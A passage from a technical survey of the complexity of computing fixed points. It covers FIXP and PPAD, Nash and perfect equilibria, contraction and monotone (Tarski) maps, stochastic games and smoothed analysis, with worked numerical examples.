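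FIXP also contains every problem that reduces to a basic one, provided each coordinate of the solution has the form ay + b, where y is a single coordinate of the fixed point and a and b are rational numbers computable in polynomial time. Reductions are restricted to this form because a computer works only with an approximation of the fixed point. An error of at most ε in y becomes an error of at most |a|ε in ay + b, whereas a more complicated formula might turn a tiny error into a large one.

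Since we cannot print 2 − √3 in full, Etessami and Yannakakis distinguish three things that we might compute instead:

- a rational point within ε of some fixed point, which is strong approximation;
- a comparison, such as whether the first coordinate is at least r;
- the first k binary digits of some fixed point.

The approximation version of FIXP is called FIXP_a. If there are several fixed points, any answer that is true of at least one of them is correct. Deciding whether there is a fixed point whose first coordinate is at least r can be much harder than finding a fixed point. Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to colouring a graph so that neighbours have different colours. Finding a colouring is trivial with unlimited colours, but deciding whether three are enough is NP-hard.

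The three tasks need not be equally difficult. We can compare the fixed point 2 − √3 with 0.268 without computing its digits. The polynomial x² − 4x + 1 equals −0.000176 at 0.268 and decreases on [0,1], so the fixed point is smaller than 0.268. Computing digits may not settle a comparison. If the binary digits computed so far are 0.010101, the number may be slightly below 1/3, equal to it or slightly above it, and further digits may continue the pattern.

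The class hardly depends on the details of its definition. We can require the domain to be a cube or a simplex, or allow balls and ellipsoids. We can also add gates for square roots and higher roots, or even remove division.

### What multiplication adds

Linear-FIXP restricts FIXP to circuits that multiply only by constants and do not divide by variables. These circuits compute piecewise linear maps, with up to 2^k pieces if the circuit has k max and min gates. Every such map has a rational fixed point of polynomial bit length.

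A weak approximation can be enough to find a fixed point exactly. For example, let F(x) = max(1 − 2x, x/2) on [0,1], and suppose a search has returned 0.33, which F sends to 0.34. At 0.33 the larger term is 1 − 2x, and solving x = 1 − 2x gives the exact fixed point, 1/3. A point above 0.4 would have given the wrong equation, x = x/2, but the residual |F(x) − x| there is x/2, which is more than 0.2. Any point with a residual below 0.2 therefore leads to the right equation.

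In general, we run the circuit on the approximate point and record which input each max and min gate passes on. We then use a linear program to find the point with the smallest residual among those where every gate passes on the same input as before. As in the earlier argument for two-player games, the optimum is either 0 or at least 2^-q for some polynomially large q. If the approximate point has a residual below 2^-q, the optimum must be 0, so the linear program returns an exact fixed point. Finding the approximate point is in PPAD, so the whole task is too.

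The converse also holds, because Linear-FIXP contains the PPAD-complete problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Showing this requires a different map from Nash's, because Nash's map multiplies the players' probabilities together even when there are only two players. For each player, Etessami and Yannakakis add the expected payoff of each action to its probability. They then subtract a number t from all the sums and replace negative results with 0, choosing t so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

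In matching pennies with both players choosing heads with probability 0.55, Row's sums are 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for heads and 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 for tails. Subtracting t = 0.5 gives Row new probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Column's sums are both 1.00, so Column's new probabilities are both 0.50.

The fixed points are exactly the equilibria. An action with positive probability keeps that probability only if its payoff is t, and an action with probability 0 stays at 0 only if its payoff is at most t. At a fixed point, every action in use therefore has the highest payoff.

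To find t, the circuit first sorts the sums with max and min gates. For each l, it then subtracts 1 from the total of the l highest sums and divides the result by l. The largest of these values is t. For Row, the values are 0.10 and 0.50, so t is 0.50. The circuit divides only by constants. With two players, each expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the map is piecewise linear. The same is true of polymatrix games with any number of players. Linear-FIXP therefore equals PPAD.

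When a solution is rational, a sufficiently accurate strong approximation is also enough to recover it exactly. Two different fractions with denominators up to q are at least 1/q² apart, so an approximation with an error below 1/(2q²) fits only one of them, and a standard method based on continued fractions finds it quickly. For example, if we know that the denominator is at most 10, 0.3333 can only stand for 1/3.

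### Three players are enough for every algebraic map

In a game with three players, expected payoffs contain products of two opponents' probabilities, so the map needs multiplication gates. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is FIXP-complete for any fixed number of players greater than two, and that the approximation version is FIXP_a-complete.

The hardness proof reuses the ten-player game that simulates a circuit gate by gate. The circuit had only constants as inputs in the reduction from PosSLP, but here it has variables. The proof feeds the outputs back in as inputs, so wherever a gate reads the i-th input, its gadget uses the probability that represents the i-th output. In an equilibrium, every gate has the correct value and the outputs equal the inputs, so the inputs form a fixed point.

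Before building the game, the proof rewrites the circuit so that every gate has a value between 0 and 1 on every input. It replaces max and min by square roots, using

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + √((a − b)²)/2,

postpones divisions to the end, and scales the other values as in the PosSLP reduction. After the conversion to three players, each coordinate of the fixed point is a probability of player 1 multiplied by ten times the number of gates. With 1,000 gates, we need the equilibrium to within ε/10,000 to get the fixed point to within ε, which is only four more decimal digits.

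It follows that approximating an equilibrium of a game with a hundred players is no harder, up to a polynomial factor, than approximating one with three. Division is also unnecessary, because we can turn any FIXP problem into a three-player game and then use the map with the threshold t, which needs only addition, multiplication, max and rational constants. Finding equilibrium prices is also FIXP-complete if the excess demands are given by arithmetic formulas.

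### Halving a box

Halving a box works for every FIXP problem, not just for Nash equilibria. For F(x) = (1 + x²)/4, the statement that the interval [0, 1/2] contains a fixed point is

"there are real numbers x and g with g = x², 4x = 1 + g and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2."

If it is true, we continue with [0, 1/2]; otherwise, we continue with [1/2, 1]. Here we can decide each statement from the signs of x² − 4x + 1 at the two ends, because the polynomial decreases on the whole interval.

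| Interval tested | Values at the ends | Fixed point inside? | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1/2] | 1 and −0.75 | yes | [0, 1/2] |
| [0, 1/4] | 1 and 0.063 | no | [1/4, 1/2] |
| [1/4, 3/8] | 0.063 and −0.359 | yes | [1/4, 3/8] |
| [1/4, 5/16] | 0.063 and −0.152 | yes | [1/4, 5/16] |
| [1/4, 9/32] | 0.063 and −0.046 | yes | [1/4, 9/32] |
| [1/4, 17/64] | 0.063 and 0.008 | no | [17/64, 9/32] |

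Six tests leave an interval of length 1/64, from about 0.266 to 0.281.

With more variables, checking signs at the corners is no longer enough, and each test needs a general decision method for polynomial systems. Alfred Tarski published one in 1948. John Canny showed in 1988 that a polynomial amount of memory is enough for these tests, so the PSPACE bound for Nash equilibria and Meiburg's improvement both extend to all three versions of every FIXP problem. By adding conditions to each test, we can also search for a particular fixed point, such as one with the largest possible first coordinate.

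Polynomial memory still allows exponential time. For games with a constant number of players and m actions each, *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* lists the best worst-case running times known in November 2026 for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium. James Renegar's 1992 algorithm for systems of polynomial inequalities gives

log(1/ε) · m^O(m),

and an algebraic algorithm that Lipton and Markakis published in 2004 takes time 2^O(m) multiplied by a polynomial in log(1/ε). If we ignore the constants hidden in the exponents, m = 20 gives about 10^26 for m^m and a million for 2^m. Searching a grid takes (1/ε)^O(m), so asking for twice as many digits squares the bound for the grid but only doubles Renegar's. Renegar's algorithm can also decide the statements about boxes, so strong approximation has a bound of the same kind, up to polynomial factors.

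If the number of variables is constant and the polynomials are written out in full, each test takes polynomial time. For example, a game with three players and two actions each has only three unknown probabilities, so we can approximate an exact equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of the payoffs and the number of digits.

Circuits do not have this advantage, because k squarings produce a polynomial of degree 2^k. Strong approximation is PosSLP-hard even for circuits with one variable, because gates can compute the two numbers that the PosSLP reduction compares, leaving x as the only variable. Bisection would finish after one step if we knew the sign of F(x) − x at x = 1/2, but finding that sign means solving the PosSLP instance.

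### Deciding whether a box contains a fixed point

The tests can be as hard as any question about real solutions of polynomial systems. Schaefer and Štefankovič, in *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals*, define ∃R as the class of yes-or-no problems that reduce to such questions. It contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. They prove that deciding whether a polynomial map of the cube [−1,1]^d to itself has a fixed point in the smaller cube [−1/2,1/2]^d is ∃R-complete. The polynomials are written out in full, with coefficients limited to 0, ±1/2 and ±1.

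The proof starts with the question of whether a polynomial g on the whole space has a root. The map that adds g(x) to every coordinate of x has a fixed point exactly when g has a root. For g(x) = x² − 2, the fixed points are √2 and −√2, and for g(x) = x² + 2 there are none. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because the space is unbounded.

Schaefer and Štefankovič get a map of a cube by using the fact that if g has a root, it has one within distance R/2 of the origin, where R depends only on the length of g. They leave values in the cube of radius R/2 unchanged, squeeze larger values into the layer between R/2 and R, and shrink everything by a factor of R. The new map must have a fixed point, but that point may lie in the outer layer, where it gives no information about g. The map has a fixed point in the inner cube only if g has a root. Finally, they remove the max, min and division gates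 by adding coordinates.

This and the reduction from maps to games together show that deciding whether a three-player game has a Nash equilibrium in a given box is ∃R-complete.

Halving boxes may therefore do more work than necessary, because each test decides whether a particular box contains a fixed point, while we only need to approximate any one of them. Comparisons that may refer to any fixed point seem easier. If they were as hard as ∃R, swapping "yes" and "no" in any ∃R problem would give another problem in ∃R, which Schaefer and Štefankovič consider unlikely. A faster method for strong approximation could exist even if the box tests are intractable, but it would have to avoid tests on arbitrary boxes.

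### How small a residual guarantees nearness

Algebra also limits how far a point with a tiny residual can be from a fixed point. The curve xy = 1 and the line y = 0 never meet, but they come arbitrarily close to each other. Schaefer and Štefankovič show that semi-algebraic sets cannot be extremely close in any other way. If two such sets in k-dimensional space have a positive distance, and a formula of at most s bits defines each of them, with s ≥ 5k, then their distance is at least

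2^(−2^(s+5)).

Two sets that are closed, bounded and disjoint always have a positive distance.

To apply this to a map F, consider a box of side δ that contains no fixed point. Let S be the set of all lists containing a point x in the box, the values of all gates at x, and the displacement F(x) − x. Let T be the same set with every displacement replaced by 0. Both sets are closed and bounded, and they are disjoint because the displacement is never 0 in the box. Each point of S differs from some point of T only in its displacement, so the Euclidean residual is at least 2^(−2^(s+5)) everywhere in the box.

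If we divide the whole domain into boxes of side δ, any point with a residual below this bound must lie in a box with a fixed point, and is therefore within δ of it in the maximum norm. Since s grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit and the number of digits of δ, a doubly exponentially small residual always guarantees that a fixed point is near. A larger residual is not enough in general, because the earlier map with repeated squaring can have a residual of 2^(−2^k) at a distance of 1 from the nearest fixed point.

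As a stopping rule the bound is useless. For s = 1000 it is a decimal fraction that begins with more than 10^302 zeros. Individual maps can be far better behaved. For F(x) = (1 + x²)/4, the residual is

|x − (2 − √3)| · |x − (2 + √3)| / 4,

and the second factor is at least 2.73 on [0,1], so the distance to the fixed point is never more than 1.47 times the residual. The point 0.27 has a residual of about 0.0018 and is about 0.0021 from the fixed point.

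### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

A circuit can produce such tiny numbers by repeated squaring and use them in further calculations, even though we cannot write them out. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) uses this to handle an equilibrium defined by a limit.

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But if the other player might choose A by mistake, A is the better choice. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium excludes equilibria like this one. In an ε-perfect equilibrium, every action has positive probability, and only best replies have probability above ε. Here ε bounds the probability of each mistake, not the error of an approximation. A perfect equilibrium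 is a limit of ε-perfect equilibria as ε tends to 0.

Etessami and colleagues modify the map with the threshold t so that every probability is at least ε. The modified map's fixed points are ε-perfect equilibria. In the example with ε = 0.01, if both players choose A with probability 0.01, the map raises this probability to 0.015, which rules out the bad equilibrium.

A circuit cannot take a limit, but it can use a small enough ε instead. Real algebraic geometry can be used to prove that every ε-perfect equilibrium is within δ of a perfect one if ε ≤ δ^(2^p), where p is polynomial in the size of the game. The circuit computes such an ε by starting with δ and squaring p times.

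With three or more players, approximating a perfect equilibrium is FIXP_a-complete, and so polynomially equivalent to approximating a Nash equilibrium. This was not obvious, because verifying that a given profile of a three-player game is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, whereas verifying a Nash equilibrium is easy. For two players, finding an exact perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

### Optimization inside a circuit

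To place a problem in FIXP, we need a continuous map whose fixed points solve it, and many existence proofs do not provide one. The simplest proof of Nash's theorem maps each strategy profile to the set of best replies to it and applies Kakutani's theorem, a version of Brouwer's theorem for maps whose values are convex sets. Finding a best reply is a linear program, so a gate that solves linear programs would let us turn this proof directly into a FIXP circuit.

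No gate in a FIXP circuit can output the solution of a linear program, because every gate is continuous and the solution can jump when the program's coefficients change slightly. For example, if two actions earn v₁ and v₂, the best reply plays the first with probability 1 when v₁ is slightly larger than v₂ and with probability 0 when v₁ is slightly smaller.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues get around this with a gate that has to be correct only at fixed points of the whole circuit. For the choice between two actions, we can add a coordinate y for the probability of the first action and send

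y to y + v₁ − v₂, cut off to [0,1].

This is the comparison from the PosSLP reduction, so a fixed point has y = 1 if v₁ is larger and y = 0 if v₂ is larger. If the two are equal, any y is allowed, as required. At points that are not fixed, y may be unrelated to the best reply, but this doesn't matter because only fixed points count as solutions.

Their OPT-gate does the same for linear programs and most convex optimization problems. The gate requires a bounded feasible region and a condition similar to Slater's, which in its usual form says that some point satisfies the inequality constraints strictly. We can then turn an existence proof into a proof of membership by replacing each optimization step with the gate.

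| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Equilibria of games where each payoff is concave in the player's own choice | FIXP-complete |
| Stationary equilibria of discounted stochastic games with n players | FIXP-complete |
| Prices in Arrow–Debreu markets with concave utilities | in FIXP |
| Hylland and Zeckhauser's markets with artificial money | in FIXP |
| Envy-free division of a cake into connected pieces | FIXP-complete |

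Vijay Vazirani and Yannakakis had already placed the Hylland–Zeckhauser markets in FIXP, by what Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues regard as a harder proof.

In an envy-free division of a cake, nobody prefers another person's piece to their own. Placing the problem of finding an exact envy-free division in FIXP required a new existence proof. The best-known existence proofs use Sperner's lemma or a relative of it and then take a limit, which puts approximate division in PPAD but gives no FIXP circuit. The new proof links each person to the pieces they like best and computes a maximum flow through these links, which is a linear program. The hardness result is for preferences that may depend on the whole division, not just on the piece a person receives. For additive valuations, where the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts, it was still open in 2021 whether exact division is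 FIXP-hard, or even whether approximate division is PPAD-hard.

*PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* extends the method to Linear-FIXP. Its gate uses only piecewise-linear operations and can solve linear programs and some quadratic ones. A proof that uses this gate places the exact problem in PPAD and shows that a rational solution exists.

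## How contraction and monotonicity lower the cost

For a general Lipschitz map, a point with a small residual can be far from every fixed point. A contraction rules this out, because its Lipschitz constant β is below 1. If x* is a fixed point, then

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖x − F(x)‖ + ‖F(x) − F(x*)‖ ≤ ‖x − F(x)‖ + β‖x − x*‖.

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − β gives

‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − x‖ / (1 − β).

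With β = 0.99, a residual of 10^-4 therefore puts x within 0.01 of x*. The map 0.99x on [0,1] attains this bound because its fixed point is 0 and the point 0.01 has a residual of exactly 10^-4. The inequality also implies that a contraction has only one fixed point, since a second one would have residual 0 and thus be at distance 0 from the first.

So it is enough to find a point with residual ε(1 − β) to get within ε of the fixed point. If ε = 2^-20 and 1 − β = 2^-200, this target is 2^-220, which takes about 220 bits to write. Weak approximation is in PPAD even for residuals this small if F is computable in polynomial time and meets the continuity condition, which every contraction does. Strong approximation is then in PPAD too, even when 1 − β is exponentially small in the length of the input. There is no such bound for β = 1, as the earlier map min(1, x + 10^-6) shows.

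### Repeating the map

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that every contraction of a complete space has a fixed point, and his proof is also an algorithm: start anywhere and apply F repeatedly. Each application multiplies the residual by at most β. On the unit cube with the maximum norm, the residual starts at 1 or less, so it falls to ε within

ln(1/ε) / ln(1/β) ≈ ln(1/ε) / (1 − β)

steps. For ε = 10^-4, this gives:

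| β | Steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 1 − 10^-6 | 9.2 million |
| 1 − 2^-100 | about 10^31 |

Some maps are this slow. With β = 0.99, the map 1/2 − β(x − 1/2) on [0,1] reflects each point about the midpoint and moves it slightly closer. Starting from 0, the iteration alternates between the two sides and needs 916 steps.

Mixing each new point with the starting point x_0 damps such jumps. This is Halpern iteration, which in its simplest form is

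x_(k+1) = λx_0 + (1 − λ)F(x_k).

The right-hand side is a contraction with factor 1 − λ even if F is only non-expansive. At its fixed point, F(x) − x = λ(F(x) − x_0), so on the unit cube the residual of F is at most λ. Choosing λ slightly below ε gives a weak ε-approximation in any dimension after a number of steps close to linear in 1/ε. Shrinking λ gradually reduces this to order 1/ε steps. That is fewer than Banach iteration needs when β is extremely close to 1, but 1/ε is still exponential in the number of digits of accuracy.

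Halpern iteration also works for slightly expansive maps, because (1 − λ)L can be below 1 even when L is slightly above 1. Diakonikolas shows that, on a domain of diameter 1, a number of steps near-linear in 1/ε suffices when L ≤ 1 + cε for a fixed c < 1. But scaling down the displacements of Babichenko's hard maps, as before, shows that an only slightly larger constant, L = 1 + 6864ε, makes 2^Ω(d) queries necessary in dimension d.

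L can be much larger if the map expands distances only where it moves points a long way. Write r(x) for the residual at x. Diakonikolas calls a map gradually expansive if

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α · max{r(x), r(y)}) ‖x − y‖

on a domain of diameter 1. For α up to 0.4, which allows L to reach 1.4, an adaptive version of Halpern iteration needs only order 1/ε queries.

### Cutting the cube in half

When ε and 1 − β are both exponentially small, Banach and Halpern iteration take exponentially many steps. The 2024 algorithm by Chen, Li and Yannakakis avoids this by using the answer to each query to rule out part of the cube.

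Suppose we query the centre c = (0.5, 0.5) of a square and get F(c) = (0.6, 0.4). The two diagonals divide the square into four triangles. Points in the left triangle differ from c most in their first coordinate, which is less than 0.5. If the fixed point x* were there, at distance s from c, its first coordinate would be 0.5 − s. The first coordinate of F(c) is 0.6, so F(c) would be more than s away from x*. This is impossible, because F(x*) = x* and F brings x* and c closer together. The same argument excludes the top triangle, because F lowers the second coordinate of c. So x* must be in the right or bottom triangle.

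In d dimensions there are 2d pyramids around c, one for each direction along each axis. Every query excludes at least one pyramid of each opposite pair. This removes at least half of the remaining region if c is balanced, meaning that the two pyramids of every pair contain equal volumes of that region. Chen, Li and Yannakakis proved that a balanced point always exists by constructing a continuous map whose fixed points are balanced and applying Brouwer's theorem to it.

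The region cannot shrink indefinitely. Feodorov and Haslebacher (2026), in *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions*, give a version of the proof in which no cut touches a small cube around x* until some query has a residual of at most ε. Points within

r = ε(1 − β) / (2 + 2β)

of x* are safe, and they fill a volume of at least r^d. After about d·log₂(1/r) halvings the algorithm must therefore have succeeded. The dependence on β is easy to remove by running the algorithm on (1 − ε/2)F, which differs from F by at most ε/2 and is a contraction even if F is only non-expansive. For d = 10 and ε = 10^-6, about 440 queries are enough.

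However, each balanced point is itself a fixed point of another map, and the 2024 algorithm found it by brute force, which can take time (1/ε)^d.

### Computing the query points quickly

Much of the progress in 2026 came from replacing this brute-force search. Feodorov and Haslebacher use points that are only roughly balanced, which they find by computing volumes. A query to such a point may remove as little as a 1/(4d) share of the region. Their algorithm makes about d² log(1/ε) queries and runs in time (log 1/ε)^O(d log d), which is still exponential in d.

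They then combined this with a result that now appears in Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*. The theorem splits the coordinates into two blocks. An outer algorithm searches over the second block, and for each of its queries an inner algorithm holds that block fixed and solves for the first. The query counts of the two algorithms multiply, but the slow computation between queries is done in fewer dimensions. Repeating the split to get about √d blocks of √d coordinates each balances the number of queries against the computation between them, and reduces the running time to (log 1/ε)^O(√d log d).

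Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, use a different search, which keeps a cube that contains x*. Each round moves one face of each opposite pair inward by an eighth of the side length, so after 104 rounds the side is below one millionth of its original length. A face is safe to move unless x* is within an eighth of the side length from it. The algorithm decides which faces to move by solving problems with half as many coordinates. The first answers are reliable only if x* is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm combines many of them by a weighted vote.

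In November 2026, Lu, Xiao and Fang proved a lemma in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that gives an algorithm for every map F that is non-expansive in the maximum norm. It finds a point with residual at most 2^-q in time polynomial in d and q. The method, adapted from an OpenAI preprint, uses only whether F raises or lowers each coordinate. Their bound on the number of queries grows like d^60, so the algorithm is not practical.

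| Algorithm, maximum norm | Running time |
|---|---|
| Banach iteration | log(1/ε)/(1 − β) |
| 2024 algorithm with brute-force search | (1/ε)^O(d) |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher | (log 1/ε)^O(√d log d) |
| Soleymani and Farina | (log 1/ε)^O(log² d) |
| Lu and colleagues | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |

Polynomial-time algorithms for contractions in the Euclidean norm have existed since the 1990s. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓp-contraction fixed points for even p* (Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang, 2026) extended this result to norms based on the sum of the p-th powers of the coordinates, for every even p.

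Special structure can also make a fixed point easier to find. In the ARRIVAL problem, a token moves through a graph, leaving each vertex alternately by its first and second exit. The problem is to decide whether the token reaches a given destination. With n vertices, it may make about 2^n moves. The number of departures from each vertex is, after rounding, the fixed point of a contraction in the norm that sums absolute values, with 1 − β exponentially small. Fan and Kim (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for ARRIVAL*, first replace the alternation at every vertex with an even split and solve the resulting equations. They then restore the exact rule only around the current solution and repeat. The solution is exact after at most n such corrections.

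### Stochastic games

Simple stochastic games, which Anne Condon introduced, show why contractions with β extremely close to 1 matter. The vector x lists a guess of the first player's probability of winning from each position. F replaces each guess with the maximum, minimum or average of the guesses for the possible next positions, depending on whether the first player, the opponent or chance moves at that position. None of these operations increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two such vectors, so F is non-expansive in the maximum norm.

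In these games, even an extremely small residual does not guarantee that an estimate is close to the true winning probabilities. For example, a game might have 30 positions in a row, with a fair coin deciding every move. Heads moves the token forward one position, or from the last position to the winning exit, and tails sends it back to the first position. Sooner or later 30 heads come up in a row, so the true winning probability is 1 from every position.

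If we start with 0 everywhere and apply F 30 times, each entry is the probability of winning from that position within 30 moves. For the first position this is 2^-30. The residual is the largest probability, over all starting positions, of winning on exactly the 31st move. Such a win requires the last 30 flips to be heads, so the residual is at most 2^-30, or about one billionth. Yet the true probability of winning from the first position is 1, and the estimate is still almost 0. It would take about 1.5 billion steps to reach 1/2.

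If the game stops with a small probability at every move, F becomes a contraction, and the residual gives a bound on the error. In the example, a stopping probability of 2^-60 changes the winning probability by only about 2^-29. A residual of 2^-62 then guarantees an estimate within 1/4 of the true winning probability. In general, a stopping probability with polynomially many digits is small enough, so approximating the value is in PPAD. Banach iteration may still take exponentially long.

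Lloyd Shapley introduced a more general model in 1953, in which both players choose their actions at the same time. In his model, F replaces each entry with the value of a small zero-sum game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with the guesses for the next positions. If every move ends the game with probability at least s, F is a contraction with factor 1 − s, so a residual of εs puts every entry within ε of its true value. The true values can be irrational even if the rewards and probabilities are rational.

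Soleymani and Farina's algorithm solves Condon's games exactly in quasi-polynomial time and approximates the values of Shapley's games in similar time. By the same reductions, the lemma of Lu and colleagues implies polynomial time for both tasks. A polynomial-time algorithm for Condon's games would settle a question from the early 1990s. Lu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. In their introduction they cite only a quasi-polynomial algorithm for general stochastic mean-payoff games, and their main theorem covers games with a fixed number of random positions.

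### Monotone maps

The maps for both kinds of game are also monotone, meaning that if x ≤ y in every coordinate, then F(x) ≤ F(y) in every coordinate. Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that every monotone map of a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. On a finite grid with N values per coordinate, we can find one by starting at the lowest corner and applying F repeatedly. The first step cannot go down, and by monotonicity neither can any later one, so the point must stop moving after at most d(N − 1) steps. This proof does not require continuity, and the fixed point it finds is exact.

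Binary search is faster when N is large. If F(x) ≥ x, then F maps the box of all points above x to itself, so the box contains a fixed point. To find such an x, we fix the last coordinate at its middle value and search for a fixed point of the other d − 1 coordinates. At the point this finds, F changes at most the last coordinate, so either F(x) ≥ x or F(x) ≤ x, and we can discard half the range of that coordinate. Repeating this in every dimension takes on the order of (log N)^d queries.

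*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou, Rubinstein and Yannakakis, 2019) proved that this is optimal for d = 2, since even randomized algorithms need order log² N queries. Fearnley, Pálvölgyi and Savani found an algorithm for three dimensions that also needs only order log² N queries, although it had seemed natural that each further dimension would add a factor of log N.

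Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *The Mystery Deepens*, showed that the same bound holds in four dimensions. Binary search needs only a point x in the middle slice with F(x) ≥ x or F(x) ≤ x, not a fixed point of the slice. They find such a point in a three-dimensional slice with order log N queries by keeping a set that must contain one and choosing each query so that it eliminates a constant fraction of the set. Their result left open whether order log² N queries are enough in every fixed dimension.

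Several results from October 2026 show that it is not. Liu and Wang proved in *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* that nine dimensions require order log³ N queries. Their proof starts from a search for an unknown threshold among many positions. To learn whether a position lies before or after the threshold, the algorithm must find the fixed point of a separate monotone map. The total is therefore the number of queries needed to find one such fixed point times the roughly log N comparisons of a binary search. Liu and Wang encode the whole task as a single monotone map with 4d + 1 coordinates, where d is the dimension of the separate maps. Applying the construction again adds another factor of log N to the bound. Zólomy reduced the dimension for the cubic bound to six in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ N)-Hard* (2026).

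| Dimension | Deterministic queries, up to constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | log N |
| 2 to 4 | log² N |
| 5 | at least log² N, at most log³ N |
| 6 to 10 | log³ N |

In *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound of order (log N)^(½⌈log₂ d⌉) and an upper bound of order 5^d · (log N)^⌈log₂ d⌉ for general d. The exponent of log N grows like log d, much more slowly than in the recursive binary search.

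In stochastic games, N is exponential in the size of the game. *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that for N this large, even quantum algorithms need more than polynomially many queries. An algorithm that treats the game as an arbitrary monotone map therefore cannot solve it in polynomial time, while one that uses contraction needs only polynomially many queries.

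*Monotone Contractions* (2024), by Batziou, Fearnley, Gordon, Mehta and Savani, gives an algorithm that uses both properties together. It needs order log(1/ε) queries in three dimensions and (c log 1/ε)^⌈d/3⌉ in d dimensions, for some constant c, and the computation between queries takes polynomial time. Until 2026 this gave the best known running time for approximately solving Shapley's games.

### Problems below PPAD

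Finding a fixed point of a monotone map (a Tarski fixed point) or of a contraction is in PPAD, but neither problem is likely to be PPAD-complete, because both are also in PLS. PLS ("polynomial local search") contains the search problems whose solutions exist because some quantity cannot improve forever. An instance has one circuit that computes a neighbour for each point and another that computes each point's score, and the task is to find a point whose neighbour does not score better. For a monotone map, the score can be the sum of the coordinates, which rises as we apply the map repeatedly from the lowest corner until we reach a fixed point. For a contraction, it can be the residual, which falls at every step.

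Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS ("continuous local search") in 2011, with contractions among their motivating examples. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani later proved that CLS is exactly the intersection of PPAD and PLS, so both fixed-point problems belong to it. If either were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would also be in PLS. Finding an approximate fixed point of a contraction is CLS-complete if the metric, the rule that assigns a distance to every pair of points, is part of the input instead of fixed in advance.

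Query lower bounds are hard to prove for contractions and monotone maps because each answer reveals so much. For a general Lipschitz map, a query away from the hidden path reveals almost nothing about where the path ends. When an adversary's answers must be consistent with a contraction, each query at a balanced point rules out half of the remaining region, so an exponential lower bound is impossible. When the answers must be consistent with a monotone map, each one also bounds F at every point above or below the query.

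The difficulty extends to other problems whose solution is unique. The class UEOPL describes searches along a single path whose vertices have steadily increasing scores, and it contains the problem of finding the fixed point of a monotone contraction. Researchers often build hard instances from a random function that the algorithm can only query. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) shows that this works for PPAD ∩ PLS but not for UEOPL, where polynomially many queries are enough to find the solution if computation is unlimited. Hardness in UEOPL therefore has to come from the amount of computation required.

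In *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of computational hardness to monotone maps given by circuits, by turning UEOPL instances into such maps in subexponential time. Under their strongest assumptions, which concern repeated squaring and a standard way of making interactive proofs non-interactive, no algorithm finds a Tarski fixed point in time M^o(log M) for an instance of size M, so monotonicity alone is not enough for a polynomial-time algorithm, even with white-box access.

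## Randomly perturbed problems and homotopy methods

Contraction and monotonicity restrict the maps an adversary may choose. In smoothed analysis, the adversary may choose any map or game, but must do so before small random noise is added to it. The analysis measures the expected number of steps needed to solve the perturbed problem. If this number is small for every choice, a small random change usually makes a hard instance easy. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this method in 2004 to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice, although it takes exponential time in the worst case.

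Attias, Dagan, Daskalakis, Yao and Zampetakis apply smoothed analysis to fixed points and equilibria in *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*. They consider maps from the d-dimensional unit ball to itself and measure residuals and the Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm.

### The density assumption

The assumption is that for every x, the random value F(x) has a bounded probability density, so it is unlikely to land in any particular tiny region. Shifting the whole map by one random vector satisfies this assumption. Suppose the adversary picks a map F₀ whose values all lie within 0.9 of the centre. We draw a vector e uniformly from a ball of radius σ = 0.1 and let F(x) = F₀(x) + e, with the same e for every x. The probability that F(x) lands in a given ball of radius r is then at most (r/σ)^d.

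The algorithm solves the perturbed problem, so a point with residual ε under F can have a residual of up to ε + σ under F₀.

### Discarding cells that cannot hold a fixed point

An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested the search, which covers the ball with grid points so that every point is within r of one of them. A grid point within r of a fixed point has residual at most (L + 1)r, so the algorithm can discard all grid points with a larger residual without losing the fixed point. It then halves r, queries only the points of the finer grid near those it kept, and repeats the test. Once (L + 1)r is at most ε, any remaining grid point is a weak ε-approximate fixed point.

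Without noise, the test may discard almost nothing. On [−1, 1], let F₀ map x to x + η, clipped to [−0.9, 0.9], with η slightly above ε. Nearly every grid point has residual η, so the test keeps these points until the last rounds, and the search visits on the order of 1/ε points.

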